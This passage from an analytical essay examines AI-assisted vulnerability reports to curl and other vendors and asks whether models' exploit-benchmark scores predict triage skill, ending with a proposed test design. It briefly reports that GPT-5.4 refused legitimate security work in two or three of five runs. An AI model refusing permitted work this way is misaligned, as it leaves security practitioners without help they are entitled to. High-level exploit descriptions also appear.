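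For years, more than 15% of the submissions described a real vulnerability. In December 2024, Stenberg (2024), in the newsletter *Daniel's week*, put the valid share at about 7%, roughly equal to the share of obviously bad AI-written reports, or slop. The project was then getting about two reports a week. In 2025 the valid share fell below 5%, so the maintainers had to read more than 20 reports, on average, to find one vulnerability.

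Even reports that were not obvious slop got worse, and Stenberg presumes that AI had misled the people who submitted them too. But AI was not necessarily the only cause of the decline. Stenberg also suggests that the bounty's first five years may have used up the easily found flaws, which would lower the valid share even if reporters were as careful as before. The bounty ended on January 31, 2026.

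### Good reports of ordinary bugs

Ending payments did not reduce the flow of reports for long. In his October talk, Stenberg described the reports as going from slop to "high quality in large volumes". *curl on OSS-Scanner* and other recent posts date the change to spring 2026, after which fabricated reports practically disappeared. All of the hundreds of reports that curl received in the following months involved AI in some way. Most included a working script to trigger the problem, which used to take a reporter a lot of effort to produce.

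Better reports take longer to reject. Maintainers can quickly check that a function invented in a slop report doesn't exist, but when a report correctly describes strange behavior, they have to work out whether it endangers anyone. In his talk, Stenberg estimates that this takes hours to days per issue. He also quotes the company Contrast Security on a scan of a 1.8-million-line application that cost $315 in AI fees and produced 3,560 findings. Having engineers review them at half an hour each would cost about $128,000, some 400 times as much as the scan.

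On average, about 43% of the reports earlier in 2026 described a real bug that was not a vulnerability. Stenberg says AI is great at finding bugs but "still weak at understanding security context". For curl, that context includes what the documentation warns against and what real applications do. The AI-assisted reports often describe real bugs that nobody would be attacked through. Many combine options in a sequence that no sensible program would use. Others describe a failure that happens every time, so any developer who caused it would notice at once.

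curl's first encounter with Mythos showed a milder version of the problem. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, had no direct access to the model and Security Affairs' *The world’s most “Dangerous” AI, Anthropic’s Mythos, found only one flaw* notes that Stenberg saw only a generated report. It listed five findings. According to Garrity's account, the curl team confirmed one as a vulnerability, called another an ordinary bug and rejected three as false. The confirmed one was of low severity.

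Some experts quoted in SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* attribute this to curl's strong security, not to a weak model. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, agrees at least that decades of steady work have made the code unusually well checked. The result is weak evidence of how many flaws Mythos would find elsewhere, and five findings are too few for a reliable error rate. But code with few flaws left has a low base rate of real bugs, so a high share of false alarms is expected.

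It was also a poor guide to the vulnerabilities that remained in curl. On September 15, an Anthropic employee using OSS Scanner reported one of the worst curl vulnerabilities in years, CVE-2026-92392. A malicious server can interrupt an upload in a way that leaves curl using memory it has already freed, then fill that memory with its own data and run code on the victim's machine. The curl team confirmed the vulnerability within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks.

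The team rated the flaw high instead of critical, even though an attacker can use it to run code remotely. The attack requires the victim to upload about 135 kilobytes to the attacker's server. The attacker also has to know how the victim's system arranges its memory, which varies with the operating system and the application, and can use only about 23 bytes of attack data. Stenberg expects that a real attempt would most likely end in a crash. A rater who considered only the working exploit could reasonably have chosen critical.

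### Forty-five reports in one morning

OSS Scanner's first full report to curl is the cleanest measurement in the project's record because the maintainers judged every finding. On November 5, the scanner sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email, one rated medium and 44 low. It listed another 23 findings separately as ordinary bugs, so it had already tried to sort bugs from vulnerabilities.

| curl's verdict | Findings |
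|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the scanner's 45 findings, 41 (91%) were real problems, but only five (11%) were vulnerabilities. The 91% is close to the validity rates on Anthropic's dashboard, and the gap between 91% and 11% may explain much of the disagreement between the company and its critics. An outside firm asked to reproduce the bugs would accept most of the 41, while a maintainer deciding which ones to warn users about would publish five.

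The completely wrong finding was potentially harmful because its proposed patch would have replaced curl's correct code with code containing the vulnerability the report described.

Some of the 36 ordinary bugs would have counted as low-severity vulnerabilities a year or two earlier. curl has been raising its requirements for that level under the pressure of reports, partly because every confirmed vulnerability needs a CVE and creates work for everyone who uses the software. The model probably learned what counts as a vulnerability from a period when the requirements were lower. Stenberg also points out that human reporters are bad at telling vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs. Still, the 11% was below curl's average for 2026, and the 80% share of ordinary bugs was well above the usual 43%.

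The maintainers had not yet examined the 23 findings that the scanner called ordinary bugs. Their verdicts would show whether it also mistakes vulnerabilities for harmless bugs. Stenberg thinks researchers almost never understate a problem, and curl now relies on this. Since October 26, it has asked people to post low- and medium-severity reports in public, where anyone can help assess them, and to keep only the serious ones private. If AI models underrate flaws, as Mythos Preview did with 38 in the Glasswing table, reporters who trust the models' ratings could accidentally publish a serious flaw.

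Before that change, the team had tried accepting no vulnerability reports in July. Stenberg says the maintainers felt relieved within days. No emergency arose, though he admits it is too early to know whether attackers benefited.

### Closing reports automatically

Bug bounty platforms and large vendors have an incentive to let AI models reject reports without waiting for a person. But a model could close a report about a real flaw, and nobody would look at it again. HackerOne's test on 38 prepared cases did not measure how often a live system rejects a genuine report.

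Outsiders rarely see such figures, Ellis suggests, because platforms work for customers they cannot name and every statistic they publish affects their business. Microsoft could speak openly about its queue because it receives the reports, fixes the flaws and pays the researchers itself.

Suppose an AI model closed all of the roughly 2,400 empty reports that Microsoft receives each month and wrongly closed 1% of the other 7,600. It would reject 76 real reports, about 3% of the 2,476 it closed. A person who rechecked 100 of the closed reports at random would find about three real ones, and the work would take roughly 100 hours. Any platform that closes reports automatically could therefore estimate its error rate with modest effort and publish it.

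Apple instead responded to a flood of AI-generated claims by capping how many reports a researcher can have open at once. A researcher who reaches the cap has to wait 30 days or ask Apple for a higher one. According to TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* (2026), citing the Financial Times, Bynario, a seven-person security company, reached the cap. Bynario had reported eight exploits to Apple in all of 2025. In 2026 it used ChatGPT to find more than 50 in three weeks, and tried to report five.

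Apple's system initially blocked the reports. One described CVE-2026-43760, a flaw in macOS Screen Sharing. A user with permission to view someone's screen could read protected files and then run commands with full control of the machine. The exploit was worth up to $200,000 on the black market. Apple has since contacted Bynario.

Ellis calls this kind of restriction a Band-Aid, acceptable for buying time but wrong as a lasting solution, because anyone who finds a vulnerability should be able to report it. The cap applies regardless of what a report contains, so it limits productive researchers as well as careless ones. Its mistakes are also easy to miss, since the Bynario reports never entered the queue and would not appear in a count of reports that Apple wrongly rejected.

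## Does discovery skill predict triage skill?

A security team choosing a model to triage vulnerability reports can look up many offense scores but hardly any triage scores. If the models that find the most flaws were also the best at judging them, the team could choose by offense score and skip most of its own testing. One can check this by ranking the same models on both skills and computing Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. For *n* models without ties, it is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks.

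### The same models on both tasks

The closest published study, *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, tested 24 configurations, each a model paired with an agent program. The researchers ran each configuration twice on one production codebase, a gateway that forwards requests to language models, whose flaws were not public at the time. Each model searched about 150 files and reported its findings, then re-examined them in a separate session and threw out those it considered false. The researchers merged findings that shared a root cause, had a model from a different family review the source code, and tried to confirm each finding with a proof of concept.

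Each configuration therefore has a discovery score, the number of confirmed security flaws, and a false-report rate. The false-report rate is the share of its surviving findings that the later review rejected or could not settle. These are nine of the 24:

| Model | Confirmed flaws per run | False-report rate |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 121.0 | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 105.5 | 10.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.0 | 5.9% |
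| GPT-5.5 | 86.5 | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.5 | 15.8% |
| Minimax-M3 | 69.5 | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 50.0 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.5 | 12.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 11.5 | 34.0% |

Across all 24 configurations, those that found more flaws tended to have lower false-report rates (rank correlation 0.46). If the two skills were unrelated, a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, would occur about 2% of the time.

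Much of this follows from how the rate is calculated, though. It divides false reports by all reports, so a model that finds more real flaws gets a lower rate even if it makes just as many mistakes. The published rates imply about six false reports per run for Sol and 21 for GLM-5.3. If we rank the configurations by number of false reports instead, the correlation drops to −0.16, so the better finders made slightly more mistakes, if anything. They still gave the maintainer a better queue because it contained more real flaws. But a triager works through a queue that someone else has filled, so it can't improve the queue by finding more flaws.

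The second session was itself a triage task, and the models did it poorly. They explicitly rejected 1,232 of their own reports, and the later review classified 680 of these as real. Many of the 680 repeated a flaw that the model had kept in another report, so the models lost fewer than 680 distinct flaws. Counting each real flaw once per run, they kept 3,979 and discarded 455, or about 10%. Some models were much stricter than others, so a low false-report rate can mean that a model found real flaws or that it readily dropped doubtful ones.

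The researchers also measured both skills again in four models, comparing a minimal prompt with a detailed one that included a map of how the program's functions connect.

| Model | Confirmed flaws, minimal → detailed | False-report rate, minimal → detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 → 80.0 | 10.0% → 5.3% |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 → 87.0 | 18.4% → 18.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 → 42.0 | 13.3% → 29.4% |
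| Gemma 4 31B | 13.0 → 25.5 | 32.3% → 32.9% |

The two numbers did not improve together, though they should have if a single skill drove both. GPT-5.5 made fewer mistakes without finding more, GLM-5.1 found more but made far more mistakes, and the other two found more at the same error rate. These figures are rough, because there were only two runs per condition and yields could shift by a third from one run to the next.

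One result favors a link between discovery and triage skill. The same four models searched for 21 known CyberGym flaws without being given descriptions. Composer-2.5 found 17, GPT-5.5 found 14, GLM-5.1 found eight and Gemma found four. In the main study, Composer and GPT-5.5 also had much lower false-report rates on the gateway (11.2% and 6.5%) than GLM and Gemma (28.4% and 20.8%). Discovery and false reports were measured on different code, so neither figure arithmetically affects the other, but four models are too few to establish a pattern.

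### Catching more and flagging more

In the gateway study, each model judged only its own findings. When models judge code that someone else selected, the ones that catch more real flaws often flag more safe code too. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* tested six frontier models on the same 150 functions, 78 of them vulnerable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 92% of the vulnerable functions and flagged 43% of the safe ones, while Codex 5.3 caught 82% and flagged 15%. Across the six models, the rank correlation between catching vulnerable functions and not flagging safe ones is about −0.5.

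A model that answers "vulnerable" more often will catch more real flaws and raise more false alarms without understanding the code any better. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) is about this problem. Snyk saw something similar when Claude models reviewed JavaScript code. The model that found the most flaws in Snyk's reference set also had the largest share of reports outside it, at 41%, though some of those may have been real flaws.

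Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* tested whether models recognize that a flaw has been repaired. Fort's company, AISLE, sells a system that works with many different models, so it has an interest in showing that the choice of model matters little. Six open-weight and smaller commercial models were each run three times on a vulnerable FreeBSD function and three times on its repaired version. All 18 runs on the vulnerable version reported the flaw, but so did 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired one. Several models wrongly claimed that a negative length could bypass the repair, although FreeBSD stores that length in a type that can't hold negative values.

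All six models scored 100% at detection, so their detection scores could not predict which would recognize the repair. Fort also graded the models on a harder OpenBSD flaw that involves integer overflow. GPT-OSS-120b earned an A+ and was the only model that never flagged the repaired FreeBSD code. Kimi K2 earned an A− but flagged the repaired code every time, while Qwen3 32B got an F but correctly left it unflagged in two runs out of three. The rank correlation between the OpenBSD grades and the repair results is close to zero, though it is based on only six models and one function for each skill.

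### Scores from separate benchmarks

Only a few models have public scores on both CyberGym, which tests whether a model can trigger a known flaw, and AWS's Deception Benchmark, which tests whether it can tell vulnerable code from safe code that looks dangerous. The models' developers reported the CyberGym scores below, and AWS reported the accuracy figures.

| Model | CyberGym | Accuracy, proof-of-exploit prompt | Accuracy, direct prompt |
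|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.5% | 58.9% | 54.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.8% | 62.9% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 77.7% | 60.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.1% | 75.9% | 58.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.6% | 75.8% | 55.9% |

From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 to Sol, the CyberGym score rose each time and accuracy fell each time. With the proof-of-exploit prompt, the five models, ordered from highest to lowest CyberGym score, rank 5th, 4th, 1st, 2nd and 3rd in accuracy, which gives a Spearman rank correlation of −0.6. With the direct prompt, the correlation is −0.3. Anthropic later revised Opus 4.6's CyberGym score to 74%, the figure Epoch AI uses. This puts Opus 4.6 just ahead of Opus 4.7 and changes the correlations to −0.7 and −0.5, respectively.

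The models that were better at triggering flaws tended to be worse at triage, but five models are too few to show that the two skills are related. If they were unrelated, a correlation of 0.6 or stronger in either direction would appear by chance 35% of the time. With five models, a correlation passes the usual 5% significance test only if the rankings on the two skills match exactly or are exactly reversed. A study would need about 19 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.6.

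On these samples, OpenAI's newer models were worse at telling vulnerable code from safe code, not just more likely to flag code. *d*′, a measure from signal detection theory, separates this ability from the readiness to say "yes". It converts the detection rate and the false positive rate into positions on a bell curve and subtracts the second from the first. A model that can't tell safe code from vulnerable code scores 0 however often it says "vulnerable". With the proof-of-exploit prompt, GPT-5.4 scores 1.70, GPT-5.5 scores 0.81 and Sol scores 0.52.

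A harder offense test weakens the negative pattern. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the launch page for that family of models, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 report comparable ExploitBench scores for five of the models that AWS tested:

| Model | ExploitBench | Accuracy, proof-of-exploit prompt | Accuracy, direct prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.5% | 58.9% | 54.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 79.3% | 77.3% |
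| GPT-5.5 | 47.9% | 62.9% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40% | 75.8% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31% | 74.7% | 62.9% |

Here the correlations are −0.3 with the proof-of-exploit prompt and 0 with the direct one. With the proof-of-exploit prompt, the three Anthropic models rank in the same order on both tests, while the two OpenAI models swap places. Any relationship between the skills may therefore depend on how a developer trains its models, and pooling the developers could hide a real relationship or create a false one.

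### Where the skills rise together

Opus 5 is the clearest case of a model improving at both discovery and triage. It built 131 working exploits in 250 attempts on Firefox 147, up from 22 for Opus 4.8, and 99 complete code-execution exploits on ExploitBench, up from two. On the Deception Benchmark, it flagged less safe code than Opus 4.8 with both prompts, and with the proof-of-exploit prompt it missed about as many real flaws. It trails Mythos 5 at building exploits, but with either prompt it was the most accurate of the 12 models AWS tested. These results show that a developer can improve both skills at once, although *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, a paper from a company that trains one model for attack and another for defense, concludes that optimizing a single model for both is "structurally impossible".

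Anthropic did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks and attributes the model's new skills to general improvement. If that's right, better reasoning about code raised both scores, and neither skill caused the other. A team could then learn as much from a model's general coding score as from its exploit score. SASTBench results fit this explanation, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 distinguished real flaws from scanners' false alarms better than Qwen3 Coder and Llama 4 Maverick, which scored no better than chance.

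Offense, too, involves more than one skill. In Anthropic's test on OSS-Fuzz projects, Opus 5 found a crash or something worse in 79.4% of targets and Mythos 5 in 80%, but Mythos 5 took full control of 13 targets and Opus 5 of only four. On Firefox, Mythos 5 produced 221 working exploits and Opus 5 produced 131. Anyone asking whether offensive skill predicts triage skill therefore has to specify whether they mean finding crashes or building exploits.

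Epoch AI attributes Mythos Preview's low false positive rate partly to the model's skill at building exploits. A working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real.

### What an exploit can settle

Epoch AI's explanation is plausible for real flaws, but an exploit can't show that code is safe. The size of the benefit depends on how the triager treats findings it fails to exploit.

Suppose a queue holds 1,000 findings, of which 100 are real. A model reads the code and accepts 60% of the real flaws and 25% of the false alarms. It then tries to exploit every finding and also accepts any it can exploit. It succeeds on some share of the real flaws, whether or not it had accepted them from reading.

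| Rule for accepting a finding | Real flaws it can exploit | Real flaws accepted | False alarms accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only | – | 60 | 225 | 21% |
| Reading or a working exploit | 50% | 80 | 225 | 26% |
| Reading or a working exploit | 90% | 96 | 225 | 30% |
| Reading only, with a 5% false positive rate | – | 60 | 45 | 57% |
| A working exploit only | 50% | 50 | 0 | 100% |
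| A working exploit only | 90% | 90 | 0 | 100% |

If the model accepts findings based on either a convincing argument or a working exploit, exploit skill helps it keep real flaws it would have dismissed, but all 225 false alarms stay in the queue. Getting better at reading safe code would improve precision far more. If the model accepts only what it can exploit, the false alarms disappear and the number of real flaws it keeps depends only on its exploit skill. An exploit score should therefore predict triage well for a team that requires working exploits, at least for flaws that can be exploited in a test environment, but poorly for a team that decides by reading arguments.

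Project Glasswing's high precision is consistent with the strict rule, because a sanitizer could confirm the crashes. But exploits can't be the only way to avoid false reports. In the gateway study, Sol and GPT-5.5 had false-report rates of about 6% even though the prompts forbade them to run the code while searching for flaws or checking their findings. On the Deception Benchmark, the same two models flagged more than half the safe samples with either prompt.

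The two results conflict less than they seem to. A false-report rate covers only what a model reports, and a model searching 150 files can skip most of the safe code and report only its high-confidence findings. AWS's test requires a verdict on every sample, including thousands designed to look dangerous. Triage is more like AWS's test in this respect, because a triager has to judge every report, including the most misleading ones.

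Practitioners' experience with Mythos Preview also complicates Epoch AI's explanation. XBOW (2026), a company that builds automated attack tools, found the model extremely powerful at auditing source code and good, though less strong, at validating exploits. XBOW called its judgment mixed and said it tends to overstate the practical relevance of its findings. According to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), Palo Alto Networks saw a false positive rate of about 30% across its products using Mythos, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5-Cyber. The rate fell as the company taught the models about the environment they were searching, which suggests that they had lacked knowledge of the deployment rather than the ability to attack.

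Being good at inventing attacks could even lead a model to raise more false alarms when nobody runs the attacks. The proof-of-exploit prompt on the Deception Benchmark asked models to describe an exploit, and a description can be convincing but wrong, like the negative length in Fort's test. The prompt cut GPT-5.4's false positive rate by about 71 points, but Sol's by only about 34. Perhaps Sol could more easily think up a plausible attack on safe code. Confirming this would require reading Sol's answers, because AWS's published figures aren't enough.

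### Severity, duplicates and likelihood

A working exploit is even less useful for the other triage judgments. Mythos Preview turned a known Firefox crash into code execution in 181 of 250 attempts (72.4%), according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Of the 27 findings by the model that the article describes, the model rated 13 too severe and one, in the command-line tool jq, not severe enough. An exploit shows what an attacker gains in the test environment, but a severity rating also has to cover what access the attacker would need in a normal installation and who could reach the flaw, which the exploit doesn't show.

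Maintainers' feedback in the gateway study also suggested that the models usually overstated severity, especially when they could not see every protection around the code. The study counted each model's critical and high findings, but nobody scored the ratings against an independent answer key, so the results don't establish whether the models that were better at finding vulnerabilities were also better at rating their severity.

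GPT-5.5 is well ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 on CyberGym, but both were just under 90% accurate on VEX-Bench, where models judge exploitability by deciding whether a flaw in a library affects a given project. In HackerOne's test of three models, better tools raised all of them to the same accuracy. Both tests included too few models to support a correlation, but they suggest that a lead on an offense test doesn't necessarily carry over to validation.

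Nobody can yet say whether discovery skill predicts skill at removing duplicates. Kim and colleagues tested two frontier models on 48 reports, and both got every report right, so the test doesn't show which is better. For exploitation likelihood, the best predictors are records of past attacks, which a model can't work out from the code however well it writes exploits. Without that data, Empirical Security's language models did far worse than EPSS.

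### Why the published scores don't line up

CyberGym and the Deception Benchmark differ in more than the skill they measure, so a model's different scores on them may not reflect a difference in skill. On CyberGym, a model can run the program and try again, while on the Deception Benchmark it gets one pass and no tools. A model trained for long agentic work might do well on the first and badly on the second without being worse at triage, because a real triage system would also give it tools.

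The CyberGym scores are also close to their ceiling. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the tasks have descriptions too vague to identify the flaw. It suspects that the practical limit is lower still because the prompt doesn't make clear that only the described flaw counts. If any crash counts, frontier models succeed more than 95% of the time. Anthropic considers the benchmark saturated and has therefore dropped it from its system cards. Small gaps between top scores are weak evidence of a difference in skill. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports such gaps, with 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, 83.8% for Mythos 5 and 81.8% for GPT-5.5. Opus 4.6's score changed by 7.4 points when it was revised, more than the 5.5-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Sol.

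AWS's method of building samples may have lowered some models' scores more than others. The benchmark keeps the samples that frontier models got wrong during its construction, so a model used in that process would score lower than an equally good model that was not. AWS did not name the models it used in its announcement. If they included GPT-5.5 and Sol but not GPT-5.4, the selection could explain part of the apparent decline.

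Refusals can make offense scores understate a model's skill. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* reports that GPT-5.4 refused legitimate security work in two or three of every five runs. To avoid this, developers usually switch off or reduce their safeguards before measuring offense skill, as OpenAI did for Sol. OpenAI says Sol's safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. A maintainer who uses the public version to reproduce a reported flaw may therefore get much less help than they would expect from its ExploitBench score.

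The choice of prompt matters about as much as the choice of model. AWS tested 12 models on the same samples with a direct prompt and a proof-of-exploit prompt, and the rank correlation between the two sets of accuracies was only 0.49. Claude Opus 4.8 came 11th with the direct prompt and tied for fourth with the proof-of-exploit prompt, while Claude Sonnet 5 dropped from second to seventh. Because the two rankings differ this much, no offense score could closely match both.

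The gateway study also has confounds. OpenAI's models ran in OpenAI's agent program, Anthropic's in Anthropic's, and most of the open-weight models in a simpler shared one. Reasoning settings varied too. The researchers therefore treat the differences in false-report rates as indicative, not as a ranking of the models' precision. Their main results also come from a single TypeScript codebase, where the most common flaws were policy bypasses, so the results may not apply to memory errors in C.

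### A test that would answer the question

Several existing benchmarks have part of what a better study needs. *HoF-Bench* (2026) runs ten models in the same agent program with the same prompts, but every task contains a real flaw, so it can't measure false alarms. *Seclens* (2026) scores 12 models on vulnerable functions and their repaired versions. It also defines a score for filtering false alarms from static analysis tools, but its dataset doesn't have tasks for that yet.

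A combined test would have two parts. In the first, every model would search the same recent code for flaws and try to exploit them, with separate scores for finding, triggering and exploiting. In the second, every model would triage the same fixed queue. The queue should mix findings from people, scanners and several AI models, because a triager rarely handles only its own findings and different models find different things. In Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks*, for example, Claude Opus and Qwen 3.6 each succeeded where the other failed when they examined whole files.

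A queue of 1,000 findings might contain 300 distinct real flaws, 200 duplicates of them, 250 reports about safe code and 250 about ordinary bugs with no security impact. Each judgment would have its own score:

| Judgment | What the queue needs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Is it new? | Differently worded reports of one flaw, and similar reports of different flaws | Pairwise precision and recall, and the number of flaws lost in a merge |
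| Is it real? | Repaired code, code with protections elsewhere, and ordinary bugs | False positive rate and false negative rate |
| How severe is it? | Flaws that several experts have rated independently | Agreement with each expert, with overrating and underrating counted separately |
| Can an attacker use it here? | The same flaw in deployments where an attack works and where something blocks it | Correct "yes" and correct "no" answers, and the reason given |
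| Will anyone exploit it? | Flaws published after the models give their forecasts | Coverage and efficiency once the outcomes are known |

With 300 real flaws, the margin of error on each model's recall would be at most about six percentage points. The false positive and false negative rates don't depend on the share of real flaws in the queue, so a maintainer whose queue has a smaller share could use them to calculate the precision to expect.

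Testing forecasts would require a larger set of flaws. The figures Jacobs reported for EPSS imply that attackers exploit about 4% of published flaws in a given month, so a set of 300 would include only about 12 exploited flaws. The organizers could add 5,000 newly published CVEs, record every model's forecasts on the day of publication, and wait to see which flaws attackers exploit. Recording the forecasts that early would keep later reports of attacks from influencing them.

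Every model should triage the queue twice, once by reading only and once with permission to build and run the software. If exploit skill reduces false alarms by helping models confirm real flaws, the strongest exploiters should improve more than the others when they can run the software. If they already lead when they can only read, a broader ability probably explains their lead. Giving every model a general coding test would help separate the two explanations. An offense score is useful for choosing a triager only if it predicts something that the coding score doesn't.

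Refusals should have their own column and not count as verdicts. Models would also need repeated runs, because a single run can be misleading. *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection* reports 25,000 trials in which 50 models each looked for 50 known flaws ten times. The flaws were chosen because models find them on some runs and miss them on others, but even so, the results varied more from run to run than simple chance would predict.

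Nineteen models would probably not be enough, because that estimate assumes that each test ranks the models reliably. When a test is unreliable, its expected correlation with another measure is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the test's reliability. If the agreement of 0.49 between AWS's two prompts is a fair guide to the reliability of a triage score, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as about 0.42, and a study would need about 42 models to detect it. Successive models from one developer also share much of their training, so 42 models from five companies would provide less evidence than 42 unrelated ones. Averaging over several prompts and runs would make the triage score more reliable and reduce the number of models needed.

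Running the test would cost less than building it. At VEX-Bench's prices of $0.08 to $1.08 per case, having 40 models judge 1,000 findings three times each would cost about $10,000 to $130,000 per condition. To build the test, experts would have to establish that the safe code is safe, rate the severity of 300 flaws and confirm which reports share a root cause. If two people each spent half an hour checking every finding, that alone would take 1,000 hours.
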